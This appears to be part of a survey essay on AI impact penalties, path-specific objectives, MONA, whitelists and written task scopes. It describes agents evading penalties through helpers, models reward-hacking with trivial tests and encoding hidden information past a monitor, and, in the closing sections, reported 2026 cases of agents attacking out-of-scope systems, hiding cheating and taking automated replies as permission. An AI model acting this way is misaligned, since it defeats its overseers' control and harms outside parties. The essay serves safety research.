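Without any extra reward, agents caused an average of 1, 1, 2 and 3 side effects per attempt in the four worlds other than the restaurant. Rewarding agents for being able to return to the starting state prevented the side effect only in the vase world. In the others, moving the box or collecting a coin already made it impossible to return, so the agent lost no further reward by pushing boxes into bad positions. The future-task reward eliminated side effects in the first three of the four worlds, and the exact calculation ran out of memory in the fourth. In the restaurant, agents given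 the future-task reward interfered with the sushi on every attempt without the baseline and on none with it.

A neural network that approximated the calculation could handle all five worlds, but less reliably. It interfered with the sushi on about 5% of attempts with the baseline and 64% without it. It averaged 0.12, 0.22, 0.53 and 1.04 side effects in the other four worlds. These results show that the baseline reduces interference and that the method can extend to slightly larger problems. But the five worlds did not include the door or a task whose result the agent might want to undo, so they did not test the reason for preferring the initial baseline or that baseline's main weakness.

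### A helper that escapes the penalty

An agent can also avoid the stepwise penalty by building another agent. The penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, so it is zero whenever the agent does nothing, whatever else is happening in the world. Armstrong pointed out that an agent could therefore build a helper, switch it on, and then do nothing while the helper acted freely. Only building the helper could incur a penalty.

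The agent can also avoid a penalty for building the helper. In Armstrong's grid world, the agent wants to reach a blue button, and the penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. The agent assembles a robot from nearby parts and programs it before giving it legs. It programs the robot not to affect the agent's journey to the red button if the agent sets off for it at once, and otherwise to pursue the agent's original goal. The agent could reach the red button just as quickly at every stage of construction, so it incurs no penalty. It then stands still, and the robot can act.

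Inaction rollouts make it harder for the agent to evade the penalty through a helper. They assume that the agent does nothing, and it really does nothing, so the helper can't be programmed to behave well in the prediction and badly in reality. The helper has to leave the agent's ability to reach the red button unchanged, but the penalty doesn't measure the helper's own ability to reach it.

Armstrong gives an example of this with the initial baseline and a penalty on gains in ability. The agent can reach the blue button by a short corridor or a 28-step detour. The corridor passes close to the red button, which increases the agent's ability to press it, so an agent with a heavy penalty takes the detour. A helper can take the corridor in 9 steps without any penalty, because the agent itself gets no closer to the red button. If rewards lose 5% of their value with each step, the helper's route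 is worth 0.63 and the detour 0.24, not counting the time it takes to build the helper.

This works only if the agent gives up some control over the helper. If the agent could order the helper to press the red button, the helper's position would count towards the agent's own ability. A penalty meant to stop the agent from gaining power therefore gives it a reason to build a helper that won't obey it.

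Designers could try to count the helper's abilities as the agent's, but they would have to define what a helper is. Armstrong points out that the agent could roll a boulder down the corridor instead. A boulder has no goals, so its abilities can't be defined by what it could do if it pursued a different one.

Penalties on lost abilities are harder to evade with a helper. With the initial baseline, an agent has to preserve its abilities either in its own body or through a helper that obeys it, so building an independent helper does not avoid the penalty. With the stepwise baseline, however, Armstrong found that a helper could defeat all the versions he considered. The loophole resembles the one where an AI's actions seem to make no difference because it has a backup, except that here the helper does all the work. Intent verification would not reliably close it, because building a helper that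 is faster or stronger than the agent brings the goal closer.

An agent can use a similar trick on itself. In Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), a robot is also penalized for changes in how quickly it could reach a red button. If it can temporarily disable its ability to move towards the button, it incurs one penalty for doing so and then walks straight to its goal without further penalties. It loses nothing useful, because its goal doesn't involve pressing the button. One reader replied that this is sometimes good, since an agent that gains only a narrow ability is safer than one that gains power in general.

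Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, concluded that the inconsistency comes from how the penalty measures ability, not from the stepwise baseline restarting at every step. The penalty measures what the agent could achieve if it pursued other goals as well as possible, and the agent can change this measurement by restricting its own future actions. Krakovna's two proposals change the reward and the timing of the baseline, so neither would remove this incentive.

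## Choosing which causal paths the agent may use

Designers can pick the routes an agent should not use and give it no credit for results it reaches that way. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call this a path-specific objective in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Unlike attainable utility preservation, it involves no impact penalty, so there is no need to exempt a route such as an output channel. Under such an objective, a recommender system that manipulates its users still gets more clicks, but it gets no credit for the extra clicks, so it has no reason to manipulate them.

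### Reading incentives off a diagram

Farquhar and colleagues work with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with separate kinds of node for the agent's decisions, its rewards and everything else. An agent has a reason to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the same test in words: the agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must raise its reward. In an example from *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Mr Jones wants green grass, so he would value control of the weather, but he can't affect it, so changing it can't be one of his goals.

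A recommender's choice of post can affect clicks by changing whether the reader stays on the site or by changing the reader's tastes. A path-specific objective removes the arrow from posts to tastes in the causal model the designers use to score the agent, but posts still change tastes in reality. Erasing a counterfactual oracle's answer physically cuts the path by which it could influence people, because nobody reads it.

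### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues propose this treatment for what they call delicate state, meaning parts of the world that are both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. People's political beliefs are an example, since designers may have no acceptable ranking of beliefs to give a machine. Another is the market price of a share, which the law forbids aiming at. The program that computes the agent's reward may also be delicate, since an agent that rewrites it can also delete the punishment for rewriting it.

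Let a be an action, ā a default action, and U the total reward. Z stands for the delicate variables, and Z with a subscript for the values they would take after that action. Then

ordinary score of a = the expected value of U(a, Zₐ)

path-specific score of a = the expected value of U(a, Z_ā)

In the path-specific score, everything except Z responds to what the agent does, while Z takes the value it would have had under the default action, Z_ā. Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a policy they trust, by using a rule for how Z changes on its own, or by assuming that Z stays as it is. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent regains an incentive to control Z.

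### Cats and pandas

A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes a recommender that lines up five posts. Each post links to the next, and the reader either clicks or leaves the site. A reader clicks on a cat post 50% of the time and on a panda post 40% of the time, but clicking on one panda post makes the reader click on every later one.

The two variables are whether the reader is still on the site and how much they like pandas, and the second is the delicate one. The table gives the expected number of clicks, with the path-specific score calculated as if nobody got hooked.

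| Posts shown | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Under the ordinary objective the recommender shows pandas, because 40% of readers click all five times. Under the path-specific objective it shows cats.

An agent with a path-specific objective can still respond to delicate state that something else has changed. In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long way. If the person has already fallen in, even because the agent knocked them in by accident, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often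 what people want. However, the agent would have no reason to pull the person out, so a path-specific objective does not encourage it to clean up after its own accidents.

### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation built by David Krueger and colleagues. Small neural networks recommend ten kinds of article to ten types of user and learn from the clicks. Users who click become more likely to come back, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, the training procedure copies the best-scoring networks over the worst, which favours networks whose users have become more predictable.

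The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but let the networks build loyalty freely. When scoring the networks to decide which to copy, they replaced users' current interests with an estimate of what those interests would otherwise have been. One version of the estimate used the original interests, another simulated a recommender that chose at random, and a third assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step.

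Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the change in interests by similar amounts, and the simulated random recommender did marginally best. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted in every version. Even a recommender that chose at random changed them, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it shows people the same topics more often.

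### Harm as a by-product

Withdrawing the credit is therefore enough only if the delicate state is stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

The panda example stops being stable if readers click on a first panda post 60% of the time instead of 40%. Five panda posts then have a path-specific score of 1.38, compared with 0.97 for cats, so the recommender shows pandas and 60% of readers get hooked, even though it has no incentive to hook them. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example, in which the content people find most interesting is also the content that would radicalise them.

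A single case of harm can show that a system is unstable, but it is hard to prove that a system is stable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for political preferences, because these already withstand pressure from many sides. The assumption seems less safe for an AI that can out-argue world-champion debaters, because the ordinary pressures on people's beliefs did not include anything so persuasive.

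*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) defines an "impact incentive" that covers both the things an agent has a reason to control and the predictable side effects of its best plan, and uses it to explain what impact penalties are for. An impact penalty could reduce the side effects that a path-specific objective allows, but designers would again have to decide which changes in people's tastes to exempt.

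### Estimating a world that never happens

Computing the panda posts' path-specific score requires knowing how readers would behave if they clicked on a panda post and did not get hooked. In the example this never happens, so no experiment can measure it. More generally, an early action changes the ordinary state, which then affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate state. To compute the score, we would have to let the ordinary state respond to the action in its direct effect on rewards but not in its effect on the delicate state, which is impossible in a single run of the world. Farquhar and colleagues say that experiments alone can identify these effects only over a single time step.

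Designers can compute them in a simulator, as in the recommender experiment, or estimate them with extra assumptions. Either way, they need a causal model that separates delicate from ordinary variables, and they need to observe the delicate ones at least partly, which is difficult when those variables are beliefs. The commenter with the pandas pointed out that a recommender could learn readers' original opinions by showing each of them only one post. That would work, but it would leave very little data to train on.

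Ignoring a path can also make an agent ignore useful evidence. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a one-step version of the idea and credited it to Chris Olah. A commenter tested a later version on a coin toss, where heads means that people will press a button. The AI earns 2 points for a paperclip if they press it and 1 point for a staple if they don't. It should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns 1.5 points on average. But Taylor's rule draws the button press independently of the toss, so the AI always makes paperclips and earns 1 point on average. The commenter wanted an AI that would notice signs that people were about to shut it down without trying to influence their decision. Simulating a default policy from the current state, as Farquhar and colleagues suggest, would avoid this problem because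 the simulation would start after the coin had landed.

### A permitted variable that stands in for a forbidden one

The objection in Armstrong and Gorman's post concerns the causal paths that designers leave open. They imagine an AI that picks opponents for players of a mobile game and whose reward is the amount the players spend. If a new player loses to an expert with a flashy, expensive weapon, the player may blame the loss on the weapon and buy one. The designers treat the player's ranking of the weapons as delicate and score the AI as if the ranking had not changed.

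Suppose a plain longsword costs £2 and a flashy mace that is no better costs £10. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it, but also learns how people fight with maces, which is a permitted effect. In the AI's data, the ranking and the skill always change together, so the data can't show which of them leads players to buy the mace:

- If the AI's model attributes the purchase to the ranking, it predicts that a player with the original ranking would buy the longsword. Both opponents then score £2.
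- If the model attributes the purchase to the skill, it predicts that the player would buy the mace anyway. The mace-wielding opponent scores £10, and the AI manipulates players exactly as it did before.

Both models fit everything the AI has seen. Even the first model leaves a tie, so the AI has no reason to prefer the honest match. More data may not help much, because players who learn about the mace without overrating it are unusual. Armstrong and Gorman give the example of an artist who buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then use the artist's behaviour to predict everyone else's.

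The researchers who developed the incentive diagrams agreed that an agent may influence something it has no incentive to control. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the forbidden variable. The commenter who gave the panda example suggested treating skill as delicate too, then any other variable that carries the same influence. Each addition makes the AI worse at raising sales, and the commenter noted that picking opponents at random would be simpler.

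### Cutting off credit for later steps

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane and Ward, 2023) used path-specific objectives to remove the paths that reward deception in two simple games. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied a related idea to language models. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes every path to reward that runs through a later step, so designers don't have to decide which parts of the world are delicate.

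In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove from the diagram that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does keep an incentive to control the approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

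The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two two-step tasks, using the same rewards for both. In one task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. Under MONA, the model earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests, because writing trivial tests no longer earned it credit for the easy passes that followed.

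In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the data the researchers built, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

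These results show that cutting a path can stop a model from learning a trick that its monitor misses. But the tasks were short and built to contain a trick. In the programming task, the researchers also had to prompt the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

The approval can reintroduce the forbidden path. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen copy acted on it. An overseer who asked a prediction market to judge the summaries might have the same problem, because traders could spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. So the approval has to depend on whether the action looks sensible to the overseer, not on how well it turns out.

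MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which gets harder as the model gets more capable. The method can also stop an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. For these reasons, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised developers in 2025 to try better monitoring first and to reserve MONA for systems whose tricks people could no longer detect.

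MONA's usefulness depends on how good the approval is. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied a small grid world from the MONA paper, where an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and be rewarded for pushing in two. In the data that the original researchers released, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time, but its approval came from a perfect solution to the task. Heath replaced this with approval from a model trained on examples. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that has barely learned to move boxes has little opportunity to cheat.

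## Lists of permitted changes and written task scopes

An overseer can approve an agent's actions one at a time, as in MONA. Designers can instead write a list of permitted changes in advance and penalise or forbid all others.

### A whitelist of object changes

In June 2018, three months before he proposed attainable utility preservation, Alex Turner posted *Worrying about the Vase* under the name TurnTrout. In it, he suggested whitelisting a few kinds of change and penalising the rest. The agent treats the world as a set of objects and keeps a probability for every class each object might belong to. It loses score in proportion to how much probability moves from one class to another, unless that move is on the whitelist.

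Suppose the agent is 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is broken glass. It knocks the object over and becomes 95% sure that it is broken glass. A probability of 0.85 has moved from "vase" to "broken glass", and the agent is penalized for all of it. If the agent cracks an egg for breakfast and "egg to omelette" is on the whitelist, a shift of the same size from "egg" to "omelette" is not penalized.

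The agent could learn the list from videos of acceptable changes, so designers would not have to write it by hand. Each permission applies in only one direction, so an agent that may turn eggs into omelettes may not do the reverse. Permissions also combine, so an agent that may turn A into B and B into C may turn A into C, which can permit more than anyone intended. For example, a forestry robot might learn from one video that trees may become firewood, and from another, filmed at a stove, that firewood may become ash. It would then be allowed to turn any number of trees into ash.

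Another version drops the classes and places each object at a point in a learned space where similar objects lie close together. The penalty for changing an object from z₁ to z₂ is the distance to the nearest permitted change:

the minimum, over all permitted changes s → e, of d(z₁, s) + d(z₂, e)

Here d is straight-line distance, s is the starting point of a permitted change and e is its end point. An agent that has seen someone make an omelette from a hen's egg would receive a very small penalty for making one from a duck's egg. The penalty for dropping the egg on the floor would depend on the distance between an omelette and a mess in the learned space.

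Turner tested the first version on 100 randomly generated grid-world levels of up to 5 by 5 squares. The agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly and lost nothing for breaking objects on the way. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With moderate noise in its perception of objects, the agent with the whitelist finished every level and broke no vases. At the highest noise settings, it failed up to about ten levels. The test shows that the penalty works, but it didn't test the exemption because no level required the agent to change an object.

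### Changes the list cannot describe

Turner argued that an incomplete whitelist leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. This is true of unpermitted changes that the agent can describe, but not of changes that its object classes cannot express. In his own example, an agent erases a hard drive by passing a powerful magnet over it, and there is no penalty because the object is still classed as a hard drive.

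The whitelist misses much of what people fear from a powerful AI for the same reason. An agent could empty a bank account, win over a voter or take control of a company without changing the class of any object. Turner borrows the example of an agent that builds a house for a homeless family. The whitelist prevents it from tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials, as it should. It also allows the agent to improve the family's fortunes, which is what people want, but only because fortunes aren't objects, so it would equally allow the agent to ruin them.

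He also found that if the agent dismisses small shifts in its beliefs as noise, it can cause a forbidden change slowly enough to escape the penalty. The agent might also come to see a floor as a collection of loose tiles, so that pulling them up would no longer count as a change.

The whitelist also gives an agent a reason to interfere with other people, because the penalty applies no matter who caused the change. An agent whose list lacks "sushi to eaten sushi" has a reason to stop a customer from eating. Turner calls such agents clingy. One possible remedy is a quota, under which the agent is penalized for a change only when that change happens more often than it would have without the agent.

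The quota also creates a loophole. Suppose ten million people would have died of cancer in a given year, and the agent cures them all. It could then cause ten million other deaths without exceeding the quota for "living person to dead person", and so without a penalty. The penalty gives this agent no reason to kill anyone, unlike the agent that kills people to restore the death rate. But it would not discourage the agent from killing people if that helped with its next task.

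A commenter on the post thought that whitelisting might help with housecleaning robots but not obviously with superintelligence, and worried that a large literature on vases would give people a false sense of security. Turner wrote in the post that he was sceptical the method would scale.

### Asking about one feature at a time

A strict whitelist can leave an agent unable to do its job. Turner suggested that if an agent noticed that one forbidden change was blocking many good plans, it could ask permission to add that change to the list. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh worked out which questions such an agent should ask.

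Their agent describes the world by its features, such as whether a certain door is open or a certain carpet is clean. The user has said that the agent may change some features and must not change others, but has not mentioned the rest. The agent treats the unmentioned features as forbidden until it has asked about them. Because questions take up the user's time, it can ask about only a few.

It chooses the questions by minimax regret, which means keeping the most it could miss out on as small as possible. Suppose a robot can take a long route that changes nothing and earns 2 points, a route across a carpet that earns 8, or a route through a closed door that earns 9, and it may ask only one question. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user says no but would have allowed the door. The robot then takes the long route and misses 7 points. If it asks about the door, the worst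 case is that the user says no but would have allowed the carpet. The robot then misses only 6 points, so it asks about the door.

In simulations, this method was much faster than checking every possible set of questions, and its questions were better than those of the best known shortcut. A 2020 follow-up by the same researchers covers the case where the agent has no safe plan without asking. The agent tries to ask as few questions as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

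These permissions are narrower than Turner's. Approval to open one door doesn't extend to other doors. If opening that door would let in a wind that breaks a vase, the vase is a separate feature, and the agent may not change it unless the user allows it. This protection works only if the agent includes the vase among its features and predicts the wind. The method also takes the user's answer as final, which is reasonable for questions about carpets but less so when the agent understands the consequences much better than the user does.

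### Pressure on the people who write the list

Under Yudkowsky's suggestion of exempting only a few good effects, the operators who approve those effects could also review the plan's other large effects, which the impact measure would identify by ranking the effects by size. This is easier than designing a penalty, because the measure only has to report every large effect, without telling good effects from bad ones.

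Operators can read only part of such a ranking, so a plan that did its damage through a thousand small effects could keep each one below the point where operators stop reading. The measure must also rate large effects as large, and several proposed measures would miss the effects of a helper that acts while the agent does nothing.

Yudkowsky also warned that the AI must not come to prefer that its operators add more effects to the approved list, or look for effects that they would approve by mistake. Suppose the AI's best plan scores 0.9 if the operators approve its main side effect, and its best alternative scores 0.5. Approval would raise its score by 0.4, so the AI has a reason to get it by whatever means work, including persuasion, and current language models already out-argue elite debaters.

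An AI may not even need to persuade its operators to approve a harmful effect. If careful operators wrongly approve only one harmful effect in a hundred, an AI that considers 500 harmful plans has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one they would approve, and it can then submit just that one. The operators' low error rate would protect them only if the AI picked plans without regard to whether they would pass.

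Turner wanted his agent to be indifferent to whether people extended its whitelist, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. The designers could add 0.4 points whenever the answer is no, so that the AI gets 0.9 either way. But then it would do best by asking for the most valuable and outrageous permission it could think of, since a refusal would earn the same score as approval. Or they could deduct 0.4 points whenever the answer is yes, so that it gets 0.5 either way. It would have scored 0.5 without asking, so even a slight delay would stop it from asking. Yudkowsky's version partly avoids this problem, because the impact measure determines what the operators see and the AI doesn't have to volunteer anything, though the AI still chooses which plan to submit.

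### Scopes written in words

Most AI agents today are language models, and people tell them in ordinary sentences what they may do. A developer might write that an agent may edit files in one folder but must ask before sending any email. The companies that train the models add general rules.

Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, has allowed a model to pursue goals on its own only within an agreed scope. The scope sets which smaller goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and check with someone. The model should also keep side effects small, especially those that are hard to reverse, and report them. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the model should likewise stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do. If a task looks impossible within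 its limits, the model should report that. It should also be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a boundary doesn't apply.

These rules are instructions, not penalties. Training may have rewarded a model for following instructions like them, but while the agent works, nobody computes R or lowers its score for stepping outside its scope. The agent interprets the list and decides whether to comply. This has advantages over Turner's whitelist. A written rule can mention bank accounts and opinions as easily as vases, and a model that understands why someone wants a car painted pink needs no exemption for the owner's surprise. But the limit depends on how well the agent interprets it and how willing the agent is to obey.

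A written scope also leaves unlisted cases open. A whitelist penalizes any change that isn't on it, but when a person writes "you may work on these three machines", it is unclear whether work on a fourth is allowed.

### How well agents kept to their scope

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a designated target. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls an action cheating if it helps to complete the task but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of the institute's tests. The institute says that every model it examined for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

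In September 2026, the institute published a test of GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the model simulated security challenges that it had already failed several times. The instructions named the parts of a network that were in scope. The public internet was not among them, but it appeared to have been left reachable by accident. Another AI model simulated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block harmful cyber activity.

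Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on outside software that nobody had asked it to touch. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which was tested on a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so the true rates could be higher.

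OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI built it after its agents broke out of an internal evaluation in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the permitted target.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the permitted target | 48% | 0% |
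| Souly and colleagues: completed an attack on outside software | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Neither row is the true rate, because how often an agent stays within its scope evidently depends heavily on the situation. A perfect result in one situation is weak evidence about others. In an update six days after the model's release, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

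The institute's figures also have a weakness, because the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. Souly and colleagues believe this suspicion may have driven some of the behaviour, but they still find the behaviour concerning. The problem also occurs outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents in one of its own cyber evaluations that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute noticed on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving its systems. These agents, too, ran with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so the case doesn't show how often a model with its normal safeguards would do the same.

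A scope can also fail because it is false. Anthropic found four incidents in which it had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent that believed what it was told had no reason to treat the systems it reached as real, so even an obedient one could have done damage.

### Exceeding a scope and stretching it

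An agent exceeds its scope when it acts on something the text doesn't permit. It stretches the scope when its action fits the words but not what the writer meant, as when designers ask for a pink coating and the agent makes one out of self-replicating machines. Most loopholes in impact penalties involve stretching, since the harm comes through something the designers exempted.

The institute tested whether agents would exceed their scope by attacking targets outside the named parts of the network. Souly and colleagues report that the model sometimes attacked a target even after classifying it as out of scope. Its stated reasons included that the attack was designed to be harmless, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, and that no other route was left.

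Under the second of these reasons, a gap in the text counts as permission. To test how much that gap mattered, the researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra out of scope in early testing and added one line to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope". This turns a list of permitted targets into a true whitelist. The model acted on outside targets in 26 of 50 runs without the line and in 4 of 49 with it.

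Most of the violations in these scenarios happened only when the list didn't mention actions outside it, and adding one sentence removed them. The model may have treated unlisted actions as permitted, or the added sentence may have reminded it of a limit it was inclined to ignore. In the four remaining cases, the model broke the limit even with the sentence in place. That is a rate of about 8%, and the rate elsewhere is probably lower because the researchers chose scenarios in which the model behaved badly. But even a low rate could cause serious trouble if an agent handles thousands of tasks.

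GPT-6 Astra also widened its scope by asking for permission. In the same ten scenarios with the original wording, it asked to do something specific in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, and the software replied to every question with the same instruction to proceed to the next step using its best judgement. In 44% of runs the model treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

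This is close to what Yudkowsky warned about, though the model didn't have to manipulate anyone to get a longer list of permitted changes. It asked a question and took a reply that didn't answer it as a yes. In Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method, a feature stays forbidden until the user says the agent may change it. An agent that follows natural-language instructions needs the same rule, and it must be able to tell an answer from a stock phrase. Its operators could help by having the software reply that nobody is available and that the request is refused.

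There is much less evidence about stretching in the strict sense. The institute counted actions against targets outside the list, so its rates would have missed an agent that treated a listed machine in a way its operators would hate. Such cases are also harder to count, because someone has to decide what the writer meant.

Operators can enforce part of a scope without relying on the agent's reading of it. If the agent's software can connect only to the machines on the list, the agent cannot reach any others, however it interprets its instructions. Souly and colleagues call such defences, along with monitoring, increasingly critical. But these barriers only stop agents from exceeding their scope and do not block anything on the list. Help Net Security also reports the institute's view that such barriers could become less reliable as models get better at escaping.
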